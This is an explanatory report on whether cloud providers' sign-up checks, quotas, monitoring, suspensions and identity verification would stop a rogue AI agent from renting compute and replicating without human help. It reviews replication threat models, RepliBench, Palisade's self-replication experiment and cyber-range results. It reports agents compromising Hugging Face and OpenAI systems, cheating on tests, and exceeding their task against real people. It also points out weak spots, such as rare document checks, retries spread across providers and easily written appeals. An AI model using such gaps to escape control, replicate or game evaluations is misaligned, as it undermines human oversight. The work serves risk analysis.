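# How the abuse defenses of cloud and hosting providers would affect a rogue AI agent acting alone

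## What would a rogue AI agent need from a cloud provider?

Cloud providers rent out computers over the internet, by the hour or month, to customers who open an account and pay. Some customers are fraudsters with stolen cards, spammers, or people who mine cryptocurrency at someone else's expense. Providers defend against this abuse by checking who signs up, limiting how much each customer can rent, watching for signs of misuse and closing accounts. People who study the risks of advanced AI have begun to ask how well these defenses would work if the customer were an AI system with no human operator.

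An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task over many steps, with tools such as a web browser or a command line. It is rogue when no person or organisation controls it. Some definitions are narrower. For example, *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) uses the word only for AI that has escaped human control and pursues its own goals. An agent's goals matter less to a provider than whether anyone controls it.

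"Rogue" is a weaker term than "loss of control", which appears in much of the policy literature. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of AI risks published in February, uses "loss of control" only for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A rogue agent on one rented server is far from meeting that definition because the provider could quickly switch the server off, though it would be closer if it could spread to other servers.

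Autonomous replication means that an AI agent obtains computers, copies itself onto them and keeps the copies running without human help. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) divides the work into earning money, acquiring computing resources, installing and maintaining copies, and adapting to obstacles and security measures. An unaided agent has no human accomplice to show their face, lend their name, open an account or sign a contract.

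### Computers, money and accounts

While an agent works for its developer, the developer supplies the computers and pays for the electricity. A rogue agent has to find both for itself, and any computer it could use belongs to someone.

How much computing power a rogue agent needs depends on whether it carries its own weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents for dangerous abilities, first described the threat in July 2023 as "autonomous replication and adaptation". *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) recounts that this framework did not require an agent to steal its weights. One of METR's sample tasks was to write a new agent that called OpenAI's model over the internet. Such an agent can run on a small, ordinary server, but it needs an account with an AI company, which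 can cut it off. An agent that carries its own weights doesn't need that account, but it does need GPUs, the processors on which large models usually run.

A rogue agent would not need many GPUs. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, while running the finished model takes a single cluster of a few. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The agent would therefore be looking for hardware that thousands of small companies already rent.

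*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five kinds of infrastructure that an out-of-control AI would depend on: data centres, networks, power, production and autonomous robots. It would need all five to function at global scale, but some of them could be enough for it to survive in one place. A rented server comes with the first three, which makes renting attractive to the agent but also lets the provider cut off all three at once.

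A rogue AI agent would need money to rent servers. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* treats the ability to acquire cryptocurrency as nearly the same as the ability to acquire resources, because holders can so easily exchange it for goods and services. That holds only if the seller accepts cryptocurrency or the agent can convert it into something the seller accepts. In most cases the agent would also need an account, which the provider uses to decide whom to serve.

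An agent could also break into other people's machines. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) studied this approach. An agent that spreads this way doesn't rent servers or sign up for an account, so a provider's screening of new customers does little to stop it, and whoever secures the machines has to do so instead.

In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) sorts rogue AI activity into four types, which are breaking into a system, breaking out of one, full escape, and infiltration from inside an organisation. Sourbut counts the first two as having occurred by October 2026 and the other two as still hypothetical. The main example is an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. Agents taking a cybersecurity test looked for the answers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and compromised its production systems between July 11 and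 13. The Hindustan Times article *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that the agents also took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. If so, they had plenty of hardware without renting any, and the incident gives little evidence about how they would have fared as cloud customers.

### One server, from sign-up to closure

Renting a server starts with a sign-up form. In the steps published by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, the customer enters an email address and password, chooses a personal or business account, gives contact details and accepts the customer agreement. The defense at this point is legal, since the agreement gives AWS somebody to hold responsible.

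Next, the customer adds a valid payment method, verifies a billing address, and enters a code received by phone. Some customers also have to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle designed to be easy for people and hard for programs. AWS uses the phone number to verify identity and confirm who owns the account, and the customer must be able to receive calls and text messages on it. A number that already belongs to another account can interfere with verification, which could hinder an agent that wants many accounts for copies of itself. In India, AWS also makes a test charge of two rupees, which it refunds.

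These published steps do not include a passport scan or a live picture of the customer's face. AWS may write to ask for more information, but for an ordinary sign-up it relies on checks that a bank and a phone company have presumably already made. Activation typically takes minutes, and at most 24 hours. Stricter providers add their own know-your-customer (KYC) check to verify that the customer is a real, identified person or company. Many also compute a fraud score, which estimates how likely a sign-up or payment is to be fraudulent, and use it to accept the customer, refuse them or pass the case to a human reviewer.

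Cloud providers set quotas, which cap the computing resources an account may hold at one time and so limit the damage from any abusive customer who gets past their other checks. Google Cloud gives different projects different quotas and may raise them as a customer uses the service more. Providers control GPUs more closely. For its interruptible GPU machines, Google Cloud requires one quota for the specific GPU model in a specific region and another for the total number of GPUs across all regions, and a customer who wants more has to request it. Providers also set rate limits, which cap how many requests an account may make in a given period.

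Once the server is running, the provider monitors for activity it knows to be abusive, or for anomalies, meaning departures from what is normal for that account or for similar customers. The examples of abuse that Google Cloud gives its customers are leaked credentials and keys, cryptocurrency mining, malware and phishing. They don't include running a language model, which is one of the main reasons people rent GPUs.

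Google Cloud also has a form on which anyone can report suspected abuse, so the victim of a scam email can set off an investigation even if Google noticed nothing odd inside its data centre. After a complaint or an automatic alert, the provider usually contacts the customer. According to an older help page, Google emails the owner of a flagged project and may suspend the project if the owner doesn't reply in time.

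Suspension stops the server, and the account stays shut unless the customer appeals successfully. Customers use Google Cloud's appeal form to explain what caused the problem, what they have done about it, whether the behaviour was intentional and whether somebody had compromised the project. The older help page promised an answer within two business days. According to a later post on Google Cloud's security forum, appeals sometimes take up to three weeks, and suspensions can cause severe outages for businesses. Providers have a reason to hold back because this harm also falls on false positives, the legitimate customers they wrongly flag or refuse.

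### Who rents out computers

AWS and Google Cloud are only one part of the market, and the defenses differ across it.

- The large clouds, with Microsoft's Azure as the third big name, sell hundreds of services to customers of every size. They can afford specialist abuse teams, and they see enough traffic to learn what abuse looks like.
- GPU rental firms such as CoreWeave and Lambda concentrate on AI work. A big order usually goes through a salesperson and a signed contract, while a small one may need little more than a card. A customer who runs a language model all day is exactly the customer they want.
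- Marketplaces for private machines match people who own spare GPUs with people who want to rent them. The marketplace handles the account and the payment, and the owner of the machine may know next to nothing about the renter.
- Cheap hosting companies rent out small servers for a few dollars a month, mostly for websites and email. Few of these machines could run a large model, but they would do for an agent that calls a model somewhere else.

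An agent that fails at one provider can try another, so the level of protection doesn't depend only on the strictest company. Two separate questions are how much protection laxer providers would offer and whether anyone could lock down computing power across the whole market, which is disputed.

### METR's threat model

METR returned to the subject in November 2024 with *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which examines whether rogue agents could grow from a few copies into a large population. In its scenario, AI models spread beyond their developers' control, and some end up running as rogue agents. These agents get money, buy computing power with it, and run more copies of themselves, while evading the authorities who would shut them down. Eventually the population is large enough to do serious harm.

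METR looked for an obstacle that would reliably break this chain and found no decisive barrier to rogue agents operating at a large scale. In its best-known example, it estimated that rogue agents would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5% of the market for business email scams. In these scams, a fraudster poses as a manager or supplier and persuades a company to send a payment to the wrong account.

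The figure shows that the money exists, but not that an agent could get it. Human gangs already compete for the same victims, and the proceeds have to go somewhere, often into a bank account that required an identity check to open. The first copy of the agent also needs a computer before it can earn anything, so the early cloud accounts matter more than the later ones.

METR reached its conclusion by reasoning through the steps and consulting experts, and did not have agents try to open accounts at real companies. A defense that is far from "decisive" can still stop most attempts, greatly slow an agent's growth, or make each copy cost more than it earns, so METR's finding leaves open how much these defenses would hinder an agent.

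METR nonetheless gave the threat lower priority than others, without concluding that agents could never replicate. The leading developers may have made a similar choice. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* notes that past versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks listed autonomous replication among the capabilities they tracked, though the UK's AI Security Institute evaluates self-replication as a precursor to AI systems evading human control.

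### What "unaided" rules out

The same paper distinguishes a replicating agent that people release deliberately from one that acts on its own initiative, and notes that the second faces additional barriers. Some of these barriers arise at sign-up. A criminal who launches an agent can open the first account himself, using his own phone and, if required, his own face, and leave the rest to the agent. An unaided agent has to complete the sign-up itself. If it pays a stranger to open the account, that also counts as help, whether or not he knows that an AI is paying him.

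An agent acting alone could still use a victim's account, since a victim is not an accomplice. Google Cloud reports that cryptocurrency mining on its service usually follows a compromise, such as a leaked credential that lets an intruder into a customer's project. The agent would then be using an account whose real owner had already passed the sign-up checks. The remaining defenses would be the quota, the monitoring and the owner checking the bill. The owner has good reason to check, because Google holds customers financially responsible for charges that result from poorly secured resources.

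Whether the agent acts alone matters because the designers of these defenses had people in mind. Providers can compare a person's face with an identity document and match their address against a payment card, and a court can issue a judgment against them by name. Some of these checks may work better against an agent than against a human fraudster, since an agent has no face or papers of its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that models could not reliably pass the identity checks required for access to cloud computing, but that was in February, and newer models would need new tests.

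Other defenses are weaker against an AI agent than against a person. A customer agreement deters people because they could be sued or prosecuted for breaking it. An AI agent is not a legal person, and its acceptance of the terms binds nobody. It can lose the account, the data on the server and whatever it has paid in advance, but the provider has no one to pursue for debts and the police have no one to arrest. The appeals form is even weaker as a test of whether the customer is human, because it asks for a written explanation, which language models are good at producing.

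## What do autonomy evaluations measure, and which defenses do they leave out?

An autonomy evaluation tests whether an AI agent can do the tasks that autonomous replication would require. Most of these evaluations take place in a sandbox, a closed test environment that usually contains simulated services. The sandbox gives every model the same conditions and keeps an agent that is practising fraud or break-ins away from real companies. But usually no one defends the simulated services, so the evaluations seldom test whether the agent can succeed when someone is trying to stop it.

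### AISI's replication tasks

RepliBench, a benchmark from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), has 20 evaluations of the skills an AI agent would need to replicate itself. The tasks include passing the know-your-customer (KYC) checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5%. By summer 2025, two models had success rates above 60%.

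The 11 tasks cover obtaining model weights, obtaining computing power, replicating onto new machines, and persisting on them. AISI compared the five best models from the third quarter of 2025 at each stage. The models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at copying themselves onto machines and keeping their access.

That order may partly reflect what the tests leave out. Banks and cloud providers guard money and computing power with identity checks, fraud scores and human reviewers, which are hard to reproduce in a sandbox. Installing software and keeping it running are mostly technical problems, so a sandbox can imitate them more closely. Outsiders can't easily judge how closely, because AISI doesn't name the models and withholds details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse.

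The 60% figure is an average over separate tasks. AISI normally gives a model 10 attempts at each task and averages the success rates across tasks. An agent that always succeeded at seven of the 11 tasks and always failed the other four would score above 60%, but it would never replicate if one of those four were essential.

An agent with more even skills would also fail often. If replication took four consecutive steps and the agent had a 60% chance of completing each, independent of the others, it would complete all four on the first try about 13% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). Retries would raise that number wherever a failure only delays the agent.

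AISI judged in the same report that models were unlikely to replicate successfully in real-world conditions, where they would have to complete several actions in sequence undetected. It added in a companion post, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, that even a perfect RepliBench score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate, or that it would try to without being asked.

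The models behind these figures are now more than a year old. Much of the newer evidence concerns a neighbouring skill, breaking into computers.

### Palisade's replication experiment

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026), the US research group Palisade Research tested several steps of replication as one continuous attempt. The agent had to break into another computer, transfer a language model's files to it, and start a working copy there.

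The weights of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 are not publicly available, so Palisade Research had the two models install Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, as Min explains in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*. Palisade reports that Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33%. Only the Qwen models copied their own weights. A small version that fits on one high-end GPU did so in 33% of attempts, and a larger version in 6% to 19%.

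These rates had risen quickly. Claude Opus 4's rate was only about 5% in May 2025, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The rate for OpenAI's models rose from 0% to 33% over roughly the same period.

A copy could also attack the next machine. In one run, the small Qwen model took 2 hours and 41 minutes to spread across four computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India after a single prompt. Min reports that the last copy was still working when the researchers ended the run.

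The set-up helped the agents a lot. The researchers told them to replicate, gave them command-line access, and pointed them at machines with planted flaws. The target machines already had GPUs that could run a model, and the software around the agent approved its commands automatically, as the website Live in the Future points out. Palisade deployed no intrusion prevention. A rogue agent would have to find suitable machines itself, and their owners might notice someone else using their GPUs.

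Palisade also built a public simulator that extrapolates from its measured success rates and replication times. Under the most favourable conditions, it projects 13,000 copies within 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Palisade presents this as an upper bound, which seems right because the simulator takes a success rate measured on machines with planted flaws and applies it to real-world machines.

The model files in the experiment totaled about 119 gigabytes. Outside experts told Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that moving that much data around a monitored company network would probably look suspicious. This objection is weaker for a GPU rental firm, because its customers routinely download files of that size.

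One of the experts, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, also argued that the most powerful models need too much hardware to spread in this way. Hardware is less of an obstacle for smaller models. According to CleverHans Lab, researchers at the University of Toronto and other institutions have built a second AI worm, which runs on a model that fits on a single GPU and uses the computing power of the machines it compromises.

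The agent didn't open an account or pay a bill, so the 81% figure doesn't show how it would have done against an identity check or a fraud score.

Part of the result carries over to rented machines, because an agent has to install a model and get it running whether it rents the machine or steals it. Replicating onto new machines was one of the weak stages in AISI's 2025 tests, but Opus 4.6 must have done at least as well at installation as the 81% it reached overall.

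### AISI's simulated company networks

AISI has tested newer models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The agent starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the range. It took over the whole network in 3 of its 10 attempts, as AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

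Mythos Preview completed 69% of the steps on average but finished only 30% of its attempts, so a high average doesn't mean that a model usually completes the whole task. The same caution applies to RepliBench scores, especially because its tasks aren't connected to each other.

The network had no active defenders or defensive tools. An agent faced no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts, so it could keep trying easily detected approaches until it ran out of budget. AISI therefore said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. On a real cloud account, one of those alerts might lead the provider to suspend the server.

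A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the same range in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the first version. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed it in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The newer Mythos Preview also solved Cooling Tower, a second range that the earlier version had never completed, in 3 of 10 attempts.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matter more for rogue agents than their scores suggest, because an agent built on one can copy its own weights without having to steal them. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, got as far through The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, which was less than seven months older. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the overall gap in cyber ability between open-weight and frontier models at four to seven months.

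Open models are also cheap to run. A full-length attempt on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, which didn't get as far. An agent that can afford one attempt at these prices can probably afford several.

On December 1, 2026, AISI published results from a harder range called Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 out of 11, not counting a run that an infrastructure fault cut short (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*).

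Zero Energy's automated defenses included software on each machine to detect malicious activity, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and a separate workstation for administrators. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run still took only 15.4 hours and cost only $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). This is strong evidence that static protections and automatic tools won't reliably hold back the best current models.

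The evidence is weaker on defenders who react to an attack. Zero Energy had no security team and no incident response, human or AI. A set-up error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the range's security design, said the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*).

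That matters for cloud providers because many of their defenses are reactive. An agent can spend 15 hours looking for a way past a fixed security setting, but a provider's abuse team can close the account in the third hour. None of these ranges had anyone who could do that. Zero Energy also simulated a company that keeps all its machines on its own premises, so it had no cloud provider.

One AISI project came closer to testing models in a real cloud. Over two weeks, AISI staff used several models to look for weaknesses in a staging version of the institute's own research platform, which AISI describes as a defended cloud environment. They found several real problems, including one that let malicious actors impersonate other users. But the models were working for the platform's owner, so the project did not test whether anyone would have cut off their access.

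### What each test supplied and what was missing

The table pairs each task with the controls an agent would face outside the test. AISI has released few details about RepliBench, so the last column of the RepliBench rows lists controls that a real company would apply and a simplified task could not fully reproduce.

| Task | What the test supplied or simulated | Real control that was missing |
|---|---|---|
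| RepliBench: pass a KYC check for a financial service | A simplified check | A bank or identity company that compares a living person with genuine documents |
| RepliBench: buy computing power | A simplified purchase | Fraud scores, approval by the card issuer, and the low quota on a new account |
| RepliBench: obtain weights | A simplified task | The developer's security around its model files (open weights need no theft) |
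| RepliBench: replicate onto new machines | A simplified task | GPU quotas and the provider's monitoring |
| RepliBench: keep access to those machines | A simplified task | Abuse complaints, unpaid bills and account suspension |
| Palisade Research's experiment: break into a machine and start a working model | Vulnerable machines with GPUs, command-line access, automatic approval of commands | Intrusion prevention and an owner who notices; the agent also had no account to open |
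| The Last Ones: take over a company network | Access to a vulnerable network | Active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for raising alerts |
| Zero Energy: take control of a hardened research network | Access to internal systems, with automated protection running | A security team and incident response |

Of these tests, only RepliBench involved opening an account or making a payment. There is therefore the least evidence about the sign-up stage, where an agent with no human accomplice should have the most trouble.

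### Reasons the scores may be too high

The missing controls are the main reason to think sandbox scores overstate real success. The tests also skip some early steps. Palisade's agents didn't have to find a target, and AISI's agents started inside the network. A rogue agent would have to complete these steps itself and could fail at any of them.

A score also depends heavily on how hard and how realistic the test is. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%) on FrontierCyber, which uses real systems, and none in the hardest group. The two tests differ in difficulty as well as realism, so realism alone may not explain the gap.

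Cheating makes the scores harder to interpret, because a model gets credit for a skill it may not have if the grader misses the cheating. AISI checked five models from OpenAI and Anthropic for cheating in cybersecurity tests and found that all of them sometimes tried shortcuts or prohibited actions. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder.

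The way evaluators score cheating can greatly change the result. METR, the nonprofit behind the rogue replication threat model, measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls to 50%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) got about 11 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

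However, cheating can still be a real success if the agent gets a server by a route nobody had planned for, since a rogue agent has no reason to follow the testers' rules.

### Reasons the scores may be too low

Testers usually don't get a model to perform as well as it could. AISI acknowledges that it often cannot fine-tune models (train them further for a task), doesn't give them as much computing power as they could use, and doesn't always build a custom scaffold (the software around a model that lets it use tools and organise its work).

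Better scaffolds can greatly improve a model's performance. When AISI spent two weeks improving one for cybersecurity tasks, the same model's success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points. To reach a 25% success rate, AISI's best scaffold needed only about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one used. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and their number largely determines the cost of a run.

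Small token budgets also hold scores down. In one of its main sets of cybersecurity tests, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare results over time. AISI found that without the limit, success rates were so high that it could no longer calculate the length of the tasks the models could handle. The Last Ones had a limit of 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit. A rogue agent that paid for its own computing would also have a budget, but it could spend more on the steps that mattered most.

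The biggest problem with the RepliBench results is probably the age of the models tested. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. Even at the 4.7-month rate, task length would have grown about tenfold between August 2025 and December 2026. Replication also requires other skills, so that multiplier doesn't apply directly to RepliBench, but the 60% score is very likely out of date for the technical tasks.

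AISI similarly described its newest results, the Zero Energy findings, as "a floor, not a ceiling" for the two models, as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*.

Sandboxes can also remove resources that would help an agent. AISI disabled internet access during the Zero Energy runs, while a rogue agent could look up documentation or download tools. Evaluators now have more reason to restrict access. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents with internet access during a cybersecurity test had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI paused its riskiest tests and introduced tighter internet controls and live monitoring before resuming most of its work. Such precautions make it harder to test agents against real providers,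 although agents have encountered live websites in other settings.

Sandbox scores may be too low, mostly because they understate agents' skill, or too high, mostly because the tests leave out providers' defenses. A better scaffold or a larger token budget would help an agent install a model and keep it running, so agents have probably improved most on the late stages where they were weak in AISI's 2025 results. Extra tokens help much less when an agent has to show a face or produce a payment card in a real person's name. Sandbox scores for those tasks could still be far too high, even for the newest models.

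## Can identity checks stop an agent with no human helper?

The strictest know-your-customer (KYC) checks require a living person in front of a camera, which an agent acting alone can't supply. How much they protect depends on how accurate they are and how many providers use them. In recent US government tests, the best systems accepted only one or two of every hundred fakes, but many people who rent a server never have to go through such a check.

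### What each kind of check establishes

When a customer enters a code texted to a phone, the provider learns that the customer can read messages sent to that number. A successful card payment shows that the customer has working card details. The provider still knows little about who the customer is. An agent can enter a code or a card number without a body, but it first has to get a phone number and a card.

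For a document check, the customer sends a picture of a passport or driving licence, and software looks for signs of forgery. A document that passes is probably genuine, but it may belong to someone else.

Face checks deal with that problem in two steps. Matching software compares a selfie with the photo on the document, and liveness detection checks whether the selfie shows a living person or something like a photograph or a mask. If both succeed, the provider has good reason to believe that the document's owner was present at sign-up, but it still doesn't know who will use the account afterward.

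Business customers may face questions about their company's registration and owners. Cloud providers have no common standard for this, but US banks must identify everyone who owns at least 25% of a company, plus one person with significant responsibility for running it. The Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN, points out that verifying a person's identity doesn't establish that the person owns or controls the company. According to National Law Review's *FinCEN's Proposed CDD Rule* (2026), banks may take the customer's word on ownership unless they have reason to doubt it. A check of this kind therefore gives good evidence that the named people exist, but weaker evidence that they are in charge. An agent that secretly ran a company would still need a real person's identity to put on the form.

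### How often document and face checks fail

These systems have two error rates. The false accept rate is the share of fakes or impostors that a system passes, and the false reject rate is the share of genuine documents or people it refuses. Judging a system takes both rates, since one that refused everyone would have a false accept rate of zero.

The best independent figures come from the Remote Identity Validation Rally, a set of tests at a laboratory in Maryland. The US Department of Homeland Security runs it with the Transportation Security Administration and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to Biometric Update's *Aware reveals double results in RIVR's biometric PAD track*. The organisers publish the results without the vendors' names, but some vendors have identified themselves.

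Document checks did worst. The testers gave seven systems identity documents from Maryland and California, along with fakes supplied through a Homeland Security laboratory. Five accepted more fakes than the test's threshold allowed, and four refused too many genuine documents, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. Only one system met both thresholds. It was apparently made by Microblink, which has published figures consistent with that result.

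Matching a face to a document went better. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that the test involved 16 vendors and 1,632 volunteers. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten systems met all the thresholds and five met a stricter set of goals, though some had trouble with the early step of cropping the face out of the document.

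Liveness detection fell in between. Twelve of the systems were passive, meaning the user only has to appear on camera, and six were active, meaning the user also has to do something. Three active systems kept accepted attacks within the threshold, but only one passive system did, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*.

The table gives the published error rates for some of the systems.

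| System | Fakes or attacks accepted | Genuine documents or people refused |
|---|---|---|
| Document check by Microblink | 0.88% | 3.15% |
| Document check no. 5 | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Document check no. 4 | over 10% | over 97% |
| Passive liveness check by Paravision | 1.7% | under 0.5% |
| Active liveness check by Idemia Public Security | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Active liveness check no. 2 | 0% | 6% |

Document check no. 4 rejected nearly all the genuine documents and still accepted more than a tenth of the fakes, so its strictness added little security. Paravision's system did well on both measures and took 2.3 seconds, which weakens the argument that face checks drive customers away. Idemia's active check took 23 seconds on average.

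Combining checks makes an impostor much less likely to succeed. If an impostor had to pass both Microblink's document check and Paravision's liveness check, and the two checks' errors were independent, about 1 attempt in 6,700 would succeed (0.0088 × 0.017). The real success rate is probably higher, because someone good at fooling one check may also be good at fooling the other.

Repeated attempts raise an agent's chance of passing an identity check. With ten independent attempts, an impostor would get at least one fake past document check no. 5 about 77% of the time, but past Microblink's only about 8% of the time. A provider can reduce this chance by refusing further attempts after a failure. An agent that spread its attempts over many providers would be harder to stop unless the providers shared what they knew.

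These figures don't directly measure an agent's chances of passing an identity check. Error rates depend on the quality of the fakes as well as on the software. The fake documents in the Maryland test came from a government laboratory, whereas an agent acting alone would have to generate its pictures and video. Biometric Update gives no separate acceptance rate for AI-generated faces, and the overall rate could overstate or understate how often they are accepted.

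There is a little evidence on AI-generated documents. In a May press release, the vendor Microblink (2025) said its software had caught every fake in IDNet, an independently made collection of synthetic identity documents. Image generators have improved since then, and the software didn't repeat its perfect score in the Maryland test, where it accepted 0.88% of the fakes. According to Biometric Update, fake identity cards were also hard to detect reliably in a 2025 research competition.

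### What a pass on a simplified KYC task shows

The KYC task in RepliBench uses a simplified check. A model that passes can presumably work out what information the form requires, put together consistent details, and submit them in the right format. An agent without these skills would fail before anyone examined its documents.

We can't tell from the agent's pass on a simplified check how often it would get through a commercial one. Document systems in the Maryland test accepted from under 1% to nearly 14% of fakes, and the simplified check may be easier to pass than any of them. A commercial service can also send a doubtful case to a human reviewer.

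A failure on the KYC task is also hard to interpret, because a model that fails it could still open an account with a provider that never asks for an identity document.

Evaluators could get a much better estimate by submitting an agent's attempts to commercial software in a closed test, with the vendor's agreement, and counting how many the software accepts. The Maryland tests show that vendors will take part in similar tests when they can stay anonymous.

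### What providers require from new customers

In 2021 the US Commerce Department asked cloud companies and others how providers verify their customers. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), commenters replied that providers don't all collect the same data, but normally require an email address and a payment method.

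Those replies are five years old, but the sign-up steps that AWS publishes today add little more than a phone code. AWS asks for more information only in some cases, so it probably requests documents when a sign-up looks doubtful rather than at every sign-up.

As a result, an agent that raises no suspicion at sign-up may never face the checks that would be hardest for it. It could still face one indirectly when it tries to get a payment card, because the law requires banks to verify their customers' identities.

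Providers have a commercial reason to leave things this way. Even Microblink's system refused 3.15% of genuine documents, so if a provider put 100,000 legitimate customers through it, about 3,150 would have to try again, wait for a human reviewer or go elsewhere. Checking only suspicious sign-ups would inconvenience far fewer people, but it would miss any agent whose sign-up the provider didn't flag as suspicious.

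### The 2024 proposal to identify foreign customers

On January 29, 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify their foreign customers' identities. The proposal followed a January 2021 executive order and mainly targeted foreign hackers, who rent US servers for an attack and then quickly move to new ones.

AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* would have required each provider to have a written Customer Identification Program. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would have had to collect the customer's name, address, email address, phone number, means and source of payment, and the IP addresses used to reach the account. It would then have had to verify the customer's identity well enough to form a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. The proposed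 rule also covers free trials and resellers, and would have required providers to keep the records for at least two years after an account closed.

Providers would also have needed a procedure for customers they couldn't verify, covering when to refuse an account, what the customer could do while checks continued, and when to close the account if the checks failed. Violations could have brought civil penalties of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was higher, and up to 20 years in prison for wilful offences, according to Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* (2024).

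An agent could not have filled in the form truthfully. The proposal defined a customer as an individual or an entity, and an individual as a natural person. It defined a company's beneficial owner as an individual who controls the company or owns at least a quarter of it. A rogue agent is none of these, so the rule's value would have depended on how well providers detected the agent's lies.

The proposal was fairly weak in that respect. It didn't require a live face or even a document, because providers could choose "non-documentary" methods, such as comparing the customer's details with other records. It also exempted US persons. Providers had to use reasonable diligence to check that a customer was one, but once they accepted the claim, the rest of the rule no longer applied. Providers could also be exempted from the identity requirements if they ran an approved programme to deter abuse.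 That exemption would have made sense for catching hackers, since a good monitoring team may stop more of them than identity forms do, but it would have removed the check that an agent without a body should find hardest to pass.

The department doesn't appear to have finalised the rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed and not enacted. The proposed rule also included a duty to report foreign customers who trained large AI models, but that part rested on President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The government could probably still issue the customer-identification part, because a March 2026 notice in the Federal Register extended the national emergency behind the 2021 order.

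### The 2026 rules on access to advanced chips

Newer US rules instead use KYC to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies and a few other groups. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allows some chip exports to China if, among other conditions, the recipient uses "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

A much broader rule took effect on November 19, 2026, with comments open until January 18, 2027, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips had been renting time on them in other countries. Suppliers now need a licence to export such chips if they know that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed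 country.

To show that it lacks such knowledge, a chip supplier must get information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre won't or can't provide enough, the supplier must presume the worst unless it can resolve the problem. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes this as due diligence "two layers deep".

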